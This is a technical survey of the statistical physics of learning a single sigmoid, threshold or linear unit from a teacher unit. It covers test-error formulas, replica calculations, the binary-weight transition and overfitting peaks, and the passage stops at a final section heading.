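# Learning a single sigmoid unit from a teacher unit: how test error depends on the sample-to-dimension ratio and the teacher's norm

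## The model: one teacher unit, one student unit, and the numbers that fix the test error

The teacher–student model is a standard tool in statistical physics and high-dimensional statistics for studying generalisation, which is how well a fitted model predicts outputs for inputs outside its training set. A unit with fixed weights, the teacher, labels random inputs. A fitting procedure then adjusts the weights of a second unit, the student, to fit the labelled examples. Because the rule behind the labels is known, the student's error on new inputs can be calculated as well as measured. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, credit the physicists Gardner and Derrida with introducing this setting for the perceptron, a single-layer network that passes one weighted sum of its inputs through an output function.

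The teacher and student are both sigmoid units, which are perceptrons with an S-shaped output function. Statisticians call the classification version logistic regression. The student's test error depends on two quantities: the sample ratio α = n/d, where n is the number of examples and d is the input dimension, and the teacher norm R, which is the length of the teacher's weight vector.

### Three teachers and a student

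Each input x is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers. Write w∗ for the teacher's weight vector and a = w∗·x for its weighted sum. Since the inputs are standard normal, a is itself normal, with mean zero and standard deviation R. Three teachers differ only in what they do with a:

- A **logistic teacher** outputs the label +1 with probability σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), and −1 otherwise. The labels are random even when the input is known.
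- A **graded teacher** outputs the real number tanh(a), which lies between −1 and +1. Nothing about it is random.
- A **threshold teacher** outputs the sign of a.

For a given input, the logistic teacher's average label is 2σ(a) − 1 = tanh(a/2), which is exactly the output of a graded teacher with half the norm. As R grows, both teachers approach the threshold teacher. Hsu and Mazumdar (2024) note in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression* that the logistic teacher's label is a fair coin flip at R = 0 and that at infinite R it only indicates which side of a hyperplane the input is on.

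The student has weights w and weighted sum b = w·x. The length of w is Q, the student norm, and the cosine of the angle between w and w∗ is r, the overlap. The student predicts sign(b) for labels and tanh(b) for graded outputs. For labels y = ±1, the usual fit minimises the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yb)) summed over the examples, sometimes with a ridge penalty on the squared length of w. Without a penalty, the loss has no minimum if some hyperplane classifies the whole sample correctly, because the loss then keeps falling as w grows. For graded outputs, the fit minimises squared error.

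### Only r and Q matter

The weights have d components, and d may be in the thousands, yet the test error depends on them through two numbers only. The reason is a symmetry of the inputs. A cloud of standard normal points looks the same after any rotation. Rotate the axes, then, so that the teacher's weights lie along the first axis and the student's weights lie in the plane of the first two. The other d − 2 coordinates of the input never enter either weighted sum. In formulas, let u and v be independent standard normal numbers. Then

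a = R u, and b = Q t, where t = r u + √(1 − r²) v.

Any test error that compares the two outputs is an average over u and v, and it depends only on R, Q and r. The same is true of larger networks, with more overlaps. *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning* (2026) treats networks with several hidden units, where one overlap for each pair of units replaces r and Q. Physicists call such quantities order parameters.

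Three test errors recur in the literature. With E for the average over u and v, they are:

- classification error = E[ σ(−R u · sign(t)) ] for a logistic teacher;
- squared error = ½ E[ (tanh(Ru) − tanh(Qt))² ] for a graded teacher;
- logistic loss = E[ log(1 + e^(Qu)) ] − r Q R E[ σ′(Ru) ] for a logistic teacher, where σ′ is the slope of σ.

Classification error depends on the student's weights only through their direction, not on Q, because multiplying them all by the same positive number does not change any predicted label.

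The squared-error formula comes from Bos's *A Realizable Learning Task which Exhibits Overfitting*. This error depends strongly on Q, because the student has to reproduce the height of the tanh curve as well as its sign. A student whose weights are all zero (Q = 0) has an error of ½ E[tanh²(Ru)], which is 0.42 at R = 5. Bos uses this value as the baseline for judging whether training has helped.

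The logistic loss takes two steps to derive. Since log(1 + e^(−b)) = log(1 + e^b) − b, averaging over the random label gives log(1 + e^b) − σ(a) b. Stein's identity for Gaussian variables then turns E[σ(a) b] into the covariance of a and b, which is rRQ, times the average slope E[σ′(a)]. The overlap therefore enters linearly. Setting the derivative in Q to zero gives the best norm for a student of given overlap:

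E[ u σ(Qu) ] = r E[ u σ(Ru) ].

The left side rises with Q. A perfectly aligned student does best with Q = R, and a student that points slightly the wrong way does best with a smaller norm than the teacher's. Unpenalised logistic regression tends to make the norm too large, which is one reason its test loss can be high even when its classification error is acceptable.

### Why the particular sample drops out

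The overlap and the student norm depend on the random sample, but they converge to definite values in the proportional limit, where n and d go to infinity with α = n/d fixed. A simple example is the student whose weights are set, without any minimisation, to the average of label times input, w = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ. Hsu and Mazumdar discuss this "linear estimator", which is near-optimal when R is small.

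Split w into its component along the teacher and the rest. The component along the teacher is an average of n independent numbers, each distributed like y u, so it converges to their mean ν = E[y u]. The rest has d − 1 coordinates. Each of them is the average of n independent standard normal numbers with random signs, hence normal with variance 1/n. Their squared length is (d − 1)/n, give or take a relative fluctuation of order 1/√d, and that converges to 1/α. The overlap of the averaging student is therefore

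r = ν / √(ν² + 1/α),

with no trace of which examples happened to turn up. A different sample would tilt the student in a different perpendicular direction by the same amount, and by the rotation argument the test error does not care which direction that is.

For a threshold teacher, ν = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. At α = 5 the formula gives r ≈ 0.87 and, by the error formula derived below, a classification error of about 0.163. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) gives 0.084 as the lowest error any method can reach at this α. Plain averaging therefore settles to a definite error, but one about twice the lowest possible.

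A student that minimises a loss is harder to analyse, because its weights depend on all the examples jointly and no such split into independent pieces exists. Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, proved that the overlap and norm still converge for convex losses with a ridge penalty, to limits given by a few equations in a few scalar unknowns. Barbier and colleagues proved the matching statement for weights drawn from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of plausible teachers given the data, at almost every value of α.

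The theory is useful even when d is not very large. Aubin and colleagues' predictions matched simulations at d = 1,000, averaged over 20 samples, across a wide range of α and penalties. Bos reports that sizes around 100 already follow the theory well. Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Ridge-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization in High Dimensions*, give an example of the remaining discrepancy at d = 100. For a threshold teacher at α = 2, they predicted that the best convex loss would reduce a standard measure of misalignment, (1 − r²)/r², to 0.853 of its value under tuned least squares. Over 50 trials they measured 0.820.

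### One closed form in full

The threshold teacher is the easiest case. Teacher and student disagree when x falls on opposite sides of their two hyperplanes. Only the projection of x onto the plane of w and w∗ matters, and the direction of that projection is uniform around the circle. If the angle between the weight vectors is θ, the two sides disagree on a pair of opposite wedges, each of angle θ, out of a full turn of 2π. The classification error is therefore θ/π, or

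arccos(r)/π.

Kuchelmeister and van de Geer (2023), in *Finite sample rates for logistic regression with small noise or few samples*, trace this identity to Grothendieck's work of 1956. An overlap of r = 0.9 still gives a 14% test error, and reducing the error to 4.5% requires r = 0.99.

Now add noise. A probit teacher outputs the sign of a + ξ, where ξ is a standard normal number independent of the input. This looks like a new problem, but it is the threshold problem with one more dimension. Append ξ to the input as coordinate d + 1. The extended input is still standard normal. The teacher's extended weights are (w∗, 1), of length √(1 + R²). The student cannot see ξ, so its extended weights are (w, 0), still of length Q. The inner product of the two is rRQ, as before, and dividing by the lengths gives the cosine rR/√(1 + R²). The wedge argument then applies word for word:

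classification error = arccos( r R / √(1 + R²) ) / π.

*On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) contains the same expression in different notation. Setting r = 1 gives the noise floor, arctan(1/R)/π, which is the error that remains when the student points exactly along the teacher. At R = 1 the floor is 0.25. The formula matches the floors of 0.032, 0.148 and 0.352 that Clarté and colleagues list for noise levels corresponding to R = 10, 2 and 0.5.

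The closed form can also be used to find the overlap from a known test error. At R = 2 and α = 10, Clarté and colleagues give a test error of 0.174 for logistic regression with a vanishing penalty. Solving for the overlap yields r ≈ 0.955, an angle of about 17 degrees. With a threshold teacher, a student at that angle would make 9.6% errors. Here its error is only 2.6 percentage points above the floor of 0.148, because a slightly tilted student disagrees with the teacher's weights only on inputs near the boundary, where the labels are nearly coin flips and choosing the wrong side adds little error. To leading order, the excess error for a probit teacher is Rθ²/(2π), which is quadratic in the angle, whereas the error for a threshold teacher is linear in it.

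### The logistic noise floor

For a logistic teacher the floor has no such tidy expression. It is the average chance that the label contradicts the sign of a:

noise floor = E[ σ(−R|u|) ].

For small R, the approximation σ(−s) ≈ 1/2 − s/4 and the mean E|u| = √(2/π) ≈ 0.798 give a floor of about 1/2 − 0.20 R.

For large R, only inputs close to the boundary receive uncertain labels, in a band whose width shrinks like 1/R. The density of |u| is nearly constant at √(2/π) in this band. With the substitution s = R|u|, the floor is approximately √(2/π)/R times the integral of 1/(1 + e^s) from zero to infinity. That integral equals ln 2, so the floor is about 0.55/R.

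Hsu and Mazumdar prove upper bounds with the same shape. Their bound agrees with the small-R result to first order. For large R it is 0.80/R, which is too high by a factor of 1/ln 2 because their proof replaces 1/(1 + e^s) with the simpler e^(−s). This doesn't affect their goal of finding how the required sample size scales, but the constant matters for calculating the actual error.

### Logistic as probit with a smaller norm

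A logistic label is also the sign of a weighted sum plus noise, but the noise is logistic instead of normal. *Beyond Modern Asymptotics for Log-Likelihood Ratios in Logistic Regression* (2026) writes the labels this way. The two distributions have similar bell shapes, but the logistic one is wider. Replacing it with a normal distribution of standard deviation s, then dividing the sum and the noise by s, gives a probit teacher with norm R/s.

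No value of s makes the replacement exact. Matching the noise floors at small R requires s = 4/√(2π) ≈ 1.60, and matching them at large R requires s = √(2π) ln 2 ≈ 1.74. Kuchelmeister and van de Geer study the reverse problem, logistic regression on probit labels, and prove an identity that links the probit norm to the norm of the best logistic fit. Working out its two ends gives a ratio of 1.60 for weak teachers and π/√3 ≈ 1.81 for strong ones. The customary compromise is about 1.7, and it does well:

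| R | Logistic noise floor | Probit formula with norm R/1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.404 | 0.409 |
| 1 | 0.325 | 0.331 |
| 2 | 0.222 | 0.224 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.104 |
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.054 |

The closed form with R/1.7 therefore gives a classification error that is off by about half a percentage point at the floor. Kuchelmeister and van de Geer prove that logistic regression with unlimited data recovers the direction of a probit teacher exactly. The student's confidence, however, stays slightly wrong. Clarté and colleagues found that for a probit teacher with R = 0.5, a logistic student's confidence of 75% is too high by about 0.0011 however large α becomes. With logistic labels, this overconfidence vanishes as α grows.

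### What the teacher norm controls

For a logistic teacher, the labels become less random as the teacher's norm R grows. An input one standard deviation from the boundary gets its more likely label 62% of the time at R = 0.5 and more than 99% of the time at R = 5.

A graded teacher's outputs have no randomness, and its noise floor is zero at every R, since a student with r = 1 and Q = R copies it exactly. For this teacher, the norm sets how curved the response is. At R = 0.5 most weighted sums are small, and tanh is nearly a straight line over them. At R = 5 about 77% of outputs lie beyond ±0.9, and the teacher is close to a step function. Increasing R makes a logistic teacher's labels less noisy but a graded teacher's task more nonlinear, so the two literatures differ in tone about whether a large norm helps.

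A large R is also hard to estimate from labels. Kuchelmeister and van de Geer give the example of two weight vectors with the same direction and lengths 10¹⁰ and 10²⁰. In a sample of any realistic size, both produce the same labels, so no method could tell them apart.

### Symbols in the main papers

Notation varies across the field. Some papers fix the noise and vary the length of the weight vector, while others fix the length at one and vary the noise or the output function's gain. These choices describe the same parameter, which is also called signal strength or inverse temperature. *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression* (Sur and Candès, 2018), on which much of the recent work builds, and its companion paper, *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018), use κ for dimensions per example and γ for the norm.

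| Work | α | R | r | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bos | α | γ | r | q |
| *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression* | 1/κ | γ | – | – |
| Aubin and colleagues | α | √ρ | m/√(ρq) | √q |
| Taheri and colleagues | δ | r | ρ | √(α² + μ²) |
| Clarté and colleagues (probit) | α | 1/τ | m/√q | √q |
| Kuchelmeister and van de Geer (probit) | n/p | 1/σ | β̂·β∗ | τ̂ |
| Hsu and Mazumdar | n/d | β | θ̂·θ∗ | – |

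Some letters mean different things in different papers. In Taheri and colleagues, r is the teacher norm, ρ is the overlap, and α is the length of the part of the student's weights perpendicular to the teacher. *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks* (2019) uses R for the overlap, following an older physics convention. Hsu and Mazumdar report the distance between the two unit vectors instead of their cosine. If r is the cosine, the distance is √(2(1 − r)), so a distance of 0.1 corresponds to r = 0.995.

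## Threshold and linear units in statistical physics, 1988 to 1996

Plain averaging has a simple formula for its overlap, but a student that must get every training example right does not. In 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner ignored the learning algorithm and calculated the volume of the set of all weight vectors that fit the examples. She used random binary labels and asked how many a perceptron can store. Within about two years, several groups had replaced the random labels with a teacher's, and the same calculation gave the first exact learning curves at a fixed sample-to-dimension ratio α.

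### The volume of consistent weights

With a threshold teacher, only the student's direction matters, so its length can be fixed at one. Let V be the fraction of the unit sphere on which a student reproduces all n of the teacher's labels. With no examples, V = 1. Each example removes the half of the sphere that gives the wrong label, leaving an intersection of half-spheres. Lucibello and Malatesta (2025) point out in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks* that such a region is always convex. It also contains the teacher, so V never reaches zero.

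Physicists call a student picked at random from this region the Gibbs student, and it is the simplest to analyse. Its typical overlap r depends on how much of the region lies at each value of r.

Averaging V over training sets seems the natural next step, and it is easy. A student at angle θ to the teacher agrees with it on one random input with probability 1 − θ/π, by the wedge argument. The share of the sphere at angle θ grows like (sin θ)^d. The average volume at angle θ therefore behaves like e^(d·S), with

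S = ln sin θ + α ln(1 − θ/π).

For large α this peaks at θ = π/α, which would give an error of 1/α. The power of α is right, but the constant is about 60% too large.

V is exponentially small in d and varies enormously between samples, so a few untypical training sets dominate its average. For example, Urbanczik (2002), in *Statistical Physics of Feedforward Neural Networks*, notes that with Gardner's coin-flip labels the average volume is exactly 2^(−n) at every α, although above α = 2 almost every training set leaves no volume at all. Physicists therefore average ln V, which, divided by d, converges to the same value for nearly every sample. They call this the quenched average, and they call the easier average of V itself the annealed average. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, still found the annealed version useful as an approximate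 theory.

### The replica calculation

Averaging a logarithm directly is hard. The replica method, borrowed from the theory of disordered magnets, uses the identity

E[ln V] = lim (E[V^m] − 1)/m as m → 0.

For a whole number m, V^m is the fraction of m-tuples of students in which every student fits the same examples. These m students are called replicas.

1. **Average over the examples.** The examples are independent, so E[V^m] is an integral over m weight vectors of pⁿ, where p is the probability that all m students agree with the teacher on one random input. The m + 1 weighted sums are jointly normal. Hence p depends only on the overlaps between pairs of students, q_ab, and on their overlaps with the teacher, r_a.

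2. **Replace weights by overlaps.** The integral over m·d weights becomes an integral over m(m + 1)/2 overlaps, and that number does not grow with d. The integrand has the form e^(d·S), where S is half the log-determinant of the matrix q_ab − r_a r_b, plus α ln p. For large d only the largest value of S counts. This is the saddle-point method.

3. **Assume replica symmetry.** Set every q_ab to one number q and every r_a to one number r. Urbanczik's justification is that relabelling the replicas changes nothing, so a unique maximum has to be symmetric.

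4. **Let m go to zero.** After the symmetric assumption, m appears in the formula as an ordinary number, and nothing prevents setting it to a fraction. For m below one, the maximum over q turns into a minimum.

The outcome is the logarithm of the volume at overlap r, per dimension:

½ [ (q − r²)/(1 − q) + ln(1 − q) ] + 2α E[ H(ru/√(q − r²)) ln H(u√(q/(1 − q))) ].

Here u is standard normal and H(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The first bracket measures the available volume on the sphere, and the second term accounts for how much fitting the examples reduces it.

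One more fact removes q. The Gibbs student knows everything about how the data arose except the teacher's weights, so from the data alone the teacher looks like just another random draw from the consistent region. Two random students therefore overlap as much as a student and the teacher do, and q = r. Lucibello and Malatesta derive this, under the name of the Nishimori condition, from Bayes' theorem. With q = r, setting the slope of the expression to zero gives the saddle-point equation

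r/√(1 − r) = (α/π) E[ e^(−ru²/2) / H(u√r) ].

This leaves one equation in one unknown, and its solution gives the Gibbs student's test error as arccos(r)/π. The table below lists numerical solutions; the last column is explained after it.

| α | Overlap r | Error of the Gibbs student | Bayes-optimal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.486 | 0.338 | 0.254 |
| 2 | 0.728 | 0.240 | 0.175 |
| 5 | 0.932 | 0.118 | 0.084 |
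| 10 | 0.981 | 0.062 | 0.044 |

At α = 5 the averaging student made 16.3% errors, so even a random consistent student is clearly better.

Step 4 is unproven, and moments at whole numbers do not in general determine what happens near m = 0. *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* (Advani, Lahiri and Ganguli, 2013) calls the method "powerful, if non-rigorous". For this problem the method gave the right answer. Barbier and colleagues' theorem on the Bayesian posterior, which covers the Gibbs student, confirmed the replica formula almost thirty years after physicists began using it.

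### Three students, three constants

As α grows, r approaches 1 and the average on the right of the saddle-point equation tends to 2.264. Then 1 − r ≈ (π/2.264α)², and since a small angle satisfies θ ≈ √(2(1 − r)), the error of the Gibbs student is

√2/(2.264 α) ≈ 0.625/α.

Géza Györgyi and Naftali Tishby worked out this case in 1990, in *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule*.

The best prediction for a new input is the majority vote of all the students in the consistent region, which does better than a student drawn at random. For large d, the consistent students' weighted sums on a given input are normally distributed around the sum given by their mean weight vector, so the vote always matches the mean vector's prediction. The mean vector has length √q, and its overlap with the teacher is r/√q, which equals √r. The Bayes-optimal error is therefore arccos(√r)/π, which gives the last column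 of the table.

Since 1 − √r is about half of 1 − r when r is near one, the angle shrinks by a factor of √2 and the error falls to 0.442/α. Manfred Opper and David Haussler derived this curve in 1991, and Aubin and colleagues give the constant as 0.4417. In a companion report, *Calculation of the Learning Curve of Bayes Optimal Classification Algorithm* (1991), Opper and Haussler found that the advantage over a Gibbs-type student also approaches √2 when the labels are noisy.

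The maximum-margin student, the consistent student whose hyperplane is farthest from the nearest example, lies between the two. On these data, logistic regression converges to it as the ridge penalty goes to zero. The replica calculation requires every example to be correctly classified and at least a distance κ from the hyperplane, then raises κ until the region of allowed weights shrinks to a point, so that q → 1. Zhong (2023), in *Non-Equilibrium Physics*, gives this calculation, including for a noisy teacher.

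Two conditions fix r and κ. One says that the volume has just vanished, and the other that r is the best overlap at that moment. For large α they involve only the ratio k = κ/θ and the product αθ, and eliminating the product leaves

φ(k)(1 − k²) = k³ Φ(k),

where φ and Φ are the normal density and distribution function. The solution is k ≈ 0.639, which gives αθ ≈ 1.572 and an error of 0.5005/α. The result goes back to Opper, Wolfgang Kinzel, J. Kleinz and R. Nehl, whose 1990 paper calls this student the "optimal perceptron". In terms of error it isn't quite optimal, but its constant is only 13% above the Bayes-optimal one, against 41% for the Gibbs student.

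All three errors fall as 1/α, and Urbanczik notes that the error of the worst student that still fits all the examples does too. So with noise-free labels and continuous weights, the choice among consistent students changes only the constant factor. The error also decreases smoothly, with no sudden drop at any α.

### Weights of plus or minus one

That changes when the teacher's weights can take only two values, +1 and −1 (up to a common scale), and the student knows it. There are then only 2^d possible students, and the problem is to count those that agree with all n examples. In 1989 Gardner and Bernard Derrida found signs of a sudden transition in this problem. Györgyi in 1990, and Haim Sompolinsky, Tishby and Sebastian Seung in *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990), used statistical physics to show that the test error can drop discontinuously to zero.

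Counting the students near the teacher explains the jump. A student that differs from the teacher in a small fraction f of its signs makes an angle of about 2√f with it. There are roughly e^(d·f·ln(1/f)) such students, and each agrees with the teacher on all αd examples with probability about e^(−2αd√f/π). For small f, √f is much larger than f ln(1/f), so the examples rule out every student near the teacher. At α = 1.245, no student that differs from the teacher in fewer than about 4% of its weights is likely to fit all the examples. Continuous weights leave no such gap, because there are always consistent students arbitrarily close to the teacher, and the typical one gets closer to the teacher gradually as α grows.

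With binary weights, the consistent students other than the teacher are far from it, and more data reduces their number without bringing the rest close. The replica calculation gives the logarithm of their number, using the same data term as before and changing only the term that counts the available weight vectors. The logarithm reaches zero at α ≈ 1.245, where Lucibello and Malatesta place the transition. Solving their equations there gives r ≈ 0.69, so just below the threshold a random consistent student still gets about 26% of new inputs wrong. Just above it, only the teacher is left and the error is exactly zero. No other transition in this family of models is as sharp, and it requires both noise-free labels and discrete weights.

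Above α = 1.245 the examples contain enough information to identify the teacher, but the teacher can still be hard to find. The poor solution, with r well below one, survives as a metastable state, much as water can stay liquid below its freezing point. A learning procedure that moves by small random steps can remain stuck there. According to Lucibello and Malatesta, the metastable state disappears only at α ≈ 1.492.

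Mathematicians soon confirmed the jump, though with looser thresholds. Eric Baum and Yuh-Dauh Lyuu, in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (1991), proved that at α = 2.0821 the probability that any ±1 student other than the teacher fits all the examples vanishes as d grows. Lyuu and Rivin, in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, lowered the threshold to 1.448 by showing that the expected number of such students vanishes above that value and grows exponentially below it. This is the annealed threshold. Between 1.245 and 1.448 the expected number still grows exponentially, but only because of rare training sets, and a typical training set rules out every student except the teacher. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, later developed this kind of counting into a general theory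 whose bounds can also have phase transitions.

### The linear unit

A linear unit outputs its weighted sum directly, without applying an S-shaped function. The eigenvalues of a random matrix determine its learning curve, so deriving the curve doesn't require the replica method. Krogh and Hertz calculated it in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons* at about the same time as the threshold results.

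The teacher outputs w∗·x, and the student starts at zero and reduces its squared error by gradient descent. Let v = w∗ − w be the difference between the two weight vectors. Its squared length is the mean squared difference between their outputs on new inputs. Training changes it according to

dv/dt = −A v, where A = (1/d) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ.

Up to a factor of α, A is the covariance matrix of the training inputs. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ, the difference shrinks as e^(−μt). Everything therefore depends on how the eigenvalues are distributed. For large d they fill the interval from (1 − √α)² to (1 + √α)² with density

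ρ(μ) = √( (μ₊ − μ)(μ − μ₋) ) / (2πμ),

where μ₋ and μ₊ are the two ends. If α < 1, a further fraction 1 − α of the eigenvalues is exactly zero, because n examples span only n of the d directions.

The student's weights stay at zero along directions with eigenvalue zero, so training ends at the minimum-norm fit, the shortest weight vector that reproduces the examples. Its error is R²(1 − α) for α < 1 and zero for α > 1. Generalisation becomes perfect at α = 1 because d equations then determine d unknowns.

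Convergence can be slow near α = 1, however. The slowest direction relaxes over a time 1/(√α − 1)², which is 1 at α = 4 but 100 at α = 1.21. At α = 1, the error decays only as 1/√t.

### Noise and the peak at α = 1

The small eigenvalues that slow training down also amplify noise. Suppose the teacher's outputs carry independent noise of variance s². Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ, the fitted weights then pick up an error proportional to s²/μ. Summing over the non-zero eigenvalues gives the error of the minimum-norm fit, measured against the teacher's noise-free output:

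- for α < 1: R²(1 − α) + s² α/(1 − α);
- for α > 1: s²/(α − 1).

Both expressions diverge at α = 1, where the smallest eigenvalues reach zero. Just below that point the student has barely enough weights to fit every noisy output exactly, and those weights must be enormous. With more examples it can no longer fit the noise exactly, and with fewer it can do so with modest weights. Krogh and Hertz put noise in the learning rule instead of the outputs. Above α = 1 the same sum over 1/μ appears and diverges in the same way. Below α = 1 their noise also makes the weights wander without limit in directions the examples do not span, which output noise cannot do.

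Weight decay, the neural-network name for a ridge penalty, shifts every eigenvalue from μ to μ + λ, so none of them is near zero any more. The price is a bias, since the penalty also shrinks the part of the weights that the data determine correctly. Krogh and Hertz treated decay and noise separately. Combining the two, for the training loss ½ Σ (y − w·x)² + ½ λd|w|², gives the error

∫ ρ(μ) (R²λ² + s²μ)/(μ + λ)² dμ,

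with the zero eigenvalues included. The integrand is smallest at λ = s²/R² for every μ separately. The best penalty is therefore the noise-to-signal ratio, whatever the value of α. At that setting the integrand reduces to R²λ/(μ + λ), which never exceeds R², and the peak is gone. For R = 1 and s² = 0.1:

| α | Error without penalty | Error with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
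| 1 | infinite | 0.27 |
| 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.084 |

With the penalty, more data always lowers the student's test error, but without it the error is higher at α = 0.9 than at α = 0.5. The teacher norm R matters here only through the noise-to-signal ratio s²/R², because doubling a linear teacher's weights just doubles its noise-free outputs.

### A linear fit to threshold labels

Threshold and linear units are combined when a linear student fits a threshold teacher's ±1 labels by least squares. The labels contain no noise, but a linear unit cannot reproduce the sign function. If the teacher's weighted input u is a standard Gaussian, the best linear approximation to sign(u) is u√(2/π), which leaves a residual of variance 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36. This residual acts like noise in the linear fit, so the peak in test error returns.

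For the minimum-norm fit, the same kind of calculation gives r² = α(1 − α)/(π/2 − α) below α = 1. The classification error falls to 0.334 at α ≈ 0.62, then rises to 0.5 at α = 1, which is no better than random guessing. It does not fall below its earlier minimum until α ≈ 1.19. Aubin and colleagues trace this peak, which later became famous as "double descent", to a 1990 paper by Opper and co-authors and a 1996 review by Opper and Kinzel.

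The signal here has variance 2/π, so the noise-to-signal ratio is (1 − 2/π)/(2/π) = π/2 − 1 ≈ 0.5708. Aubin and colleagues found, first numerically, that the best ridge penalty equals exactly this ratio at every α. The penalty removes the peak, but a linear unit still cannot match a sign. With or without the penalty, the error falls only as 0.24/√α for large α, while the error of any student that gets all the training labels right falls as 1/α.

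## Graded outputs: how a large teacher norm causes overfitting without noise, from 1993

In a linear unit, the test error rises with more data only when the student fits noise, or a residual that behaves like noise. A tanh student learning from a graded teacher has neither, because it can copy the teacher exactly. In 1993 Siegfried Bos, Kinzel and Opper used the replica method to solve the perceptron with continuous outputs. Two years later Bos found that its test error can still rise with more data, and that the teacher's norm determines whether it does.

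### Exact fitting below α = 1

The student minimises the squared error on its examples until the error is zero, so tanh(w·xᵢ) = tanh(w∗·xᵢ) for every example. Since tanh is strictly increasing, w·xᵢ = w∗·xᵢ. This gives n linear equations in d unknown weights, the same equations that a linear student of a linear teacher solves. Gradient descent from zero weights therefore ends at the same minimum-norm solution.

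That solution is the projection of w∗ onto the space that the n inputs span. A random n-dimensional subspace captures a fraction α = n/d of a vector's squared length, and the cosine between a vector and its projection is the ratio of their lengths. Hence

r = √α and Q = R√α.

At α = 1 the student equals the teacher, and the test error is zero from there on.

Below α = 1, the student's direction improves steadily as α grows. The student's and teacher's outputs differ in sign on a fraction arccos(√α)/π of new inputs, which falls from a half at α = 0 to a quarter at α = 0.5. Any overfitting must therefore come from the student's norm.

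### The critical norm 1.3371

For small α the student's weights are small, and tanh(Qt) is close to Qt. The squared-error formula then becomes a parabola in Q:

error ≈ error(0) − Q E[ t tanh(Ru) ] + ½Q².

Because t = ru + √(1 − r²) v and v is independent of u, the middle average equals r H(R), where H(R) = E[u tanh(Ru)]. Inserting r = √α and Q = R√α gives Bos's result:

error(α) ≈ error(0) − (αR/2) (2H(R) − R).

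The sign of the bracket determines whether the first examples raise or lower the test error. H(R) never exceeds √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, so 2H(R) stays below 1.60 while R grows without limit. The two are equal at the critical norm R = 1.3371, and for any larger teacher norm the first examples increase the test error. By Stein's identity, H(R) is R times the average slope of tanh over the teacher's weighted sums, so this average slope is one half at the critical norm.

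The parabola also shows how far exact fitting overshoots the best norm. The error is lowest at Q = H√α, and at twice that norm it is back to the error of a student with zero weights. Exact fitting sets Q = R√α, which is twice the best norm at R = 1.3371 and 6.4 times the best norm at R = 5, where H ≈ 0.785.

A linear student with the same weights does not make this mistake. On a new input, the teacher's weighted sum is a = b + c, where b is the student's weighted sum and c comes from the directions that the examples have not covered. Since b and c are independent, b is the best guess of a. But the sigmoid student outputs tanh(b), as if c were zero, and this is not the best guess of tanh(a). For example, when R = 5 and α = 0.07, b has a standard deviation of 1.3 and c has one of 4.8. When b is one standard deviation above zero, the student outputs 0.87, while the teacher's output averages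 only 0.21 over the possible values of c.

The straight-line approximation holds only while R√α is small, which at R = 5 means α of about 0.01 or less. The error can be calculated for every α in the limit of very large R, where both units output ±1. It is then 2 arccos(√α)/π, twice the rate at which their signs disagree. The error jumps from 0.5 to 1 as soon as there is any data and returns to 0.5 only at α = 0.5.

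### Stopping early at R = 5

During training Q grows from zero, so it passes through good values on its way to R√α. Bos described this path with the formulas for a linear student at finite temperature, which means a student whose learning contains random noise. A parameter a falls from infinity at the start of training to 1 at zero training error, and

rQ = Rα/a, r² = α(a² − α) / ( a((1 + α)a − 2α) ).

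The same two formulas describe ridge regression on the teacher's weighted sums, with λ = (a − 1)(1 − α/a). Stopping early therefore has much the same effect as a ridge penalty. The formulas are approximate for a tanh student, but after the first few steps they described training well in Bos's simulations.

Optimal training picks the value of a with the lowest test error at each α. For small α that is a ≈ R/H, which brings the student norm down to H√α. The error then falls by ½H²α instead of rising. Bos's example throughout is R = 5, and evaluating the formulas there gives these errors:

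| α | Trained to zero training error | Stopped at the best point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The exactly fitted student's test error peaks near α = 0.07 and does not fall back below 0.42 until α ≈ 0.34. With 1,000 inputs and 300 noise-free examples, this student does worse than one that always outputs zero.

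Training to zero error is optimal from α ≈ 0.6 onwards. The switch from early stopping is abrupt because, for α between about 0.5 and 0.7, the test error has two minima along the training path, one early, where the student norm is small, and one at the end. The final minimum becomes the lower of the two at α ≈ 0.6.

Bos simulated early stopping with 100 inputs and 50 trials, halting when the test error began to rise. This procedure avoids the overfitting at small α, but it always stops at the first minimum. At α = 0.65 it stops at an error of 0.28, while further training would reach 0.26. The simulation used the true test error, calculated from r and Q. In practice, one has to estimate this error from held-out examples, so the simulated curve is a best case, although Bos reports that small held-out sets came close to it in preliminary tests.

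Early stopping helps mainly when samples are small. In *Statistical Theory of Overtraining*, Amari, Murata and colleagues studied networks with random outputs and found that, in the limit of many examples, early stopping gains little even with the best possible stopping time.

### A linear student of a tanh teacher, step by step

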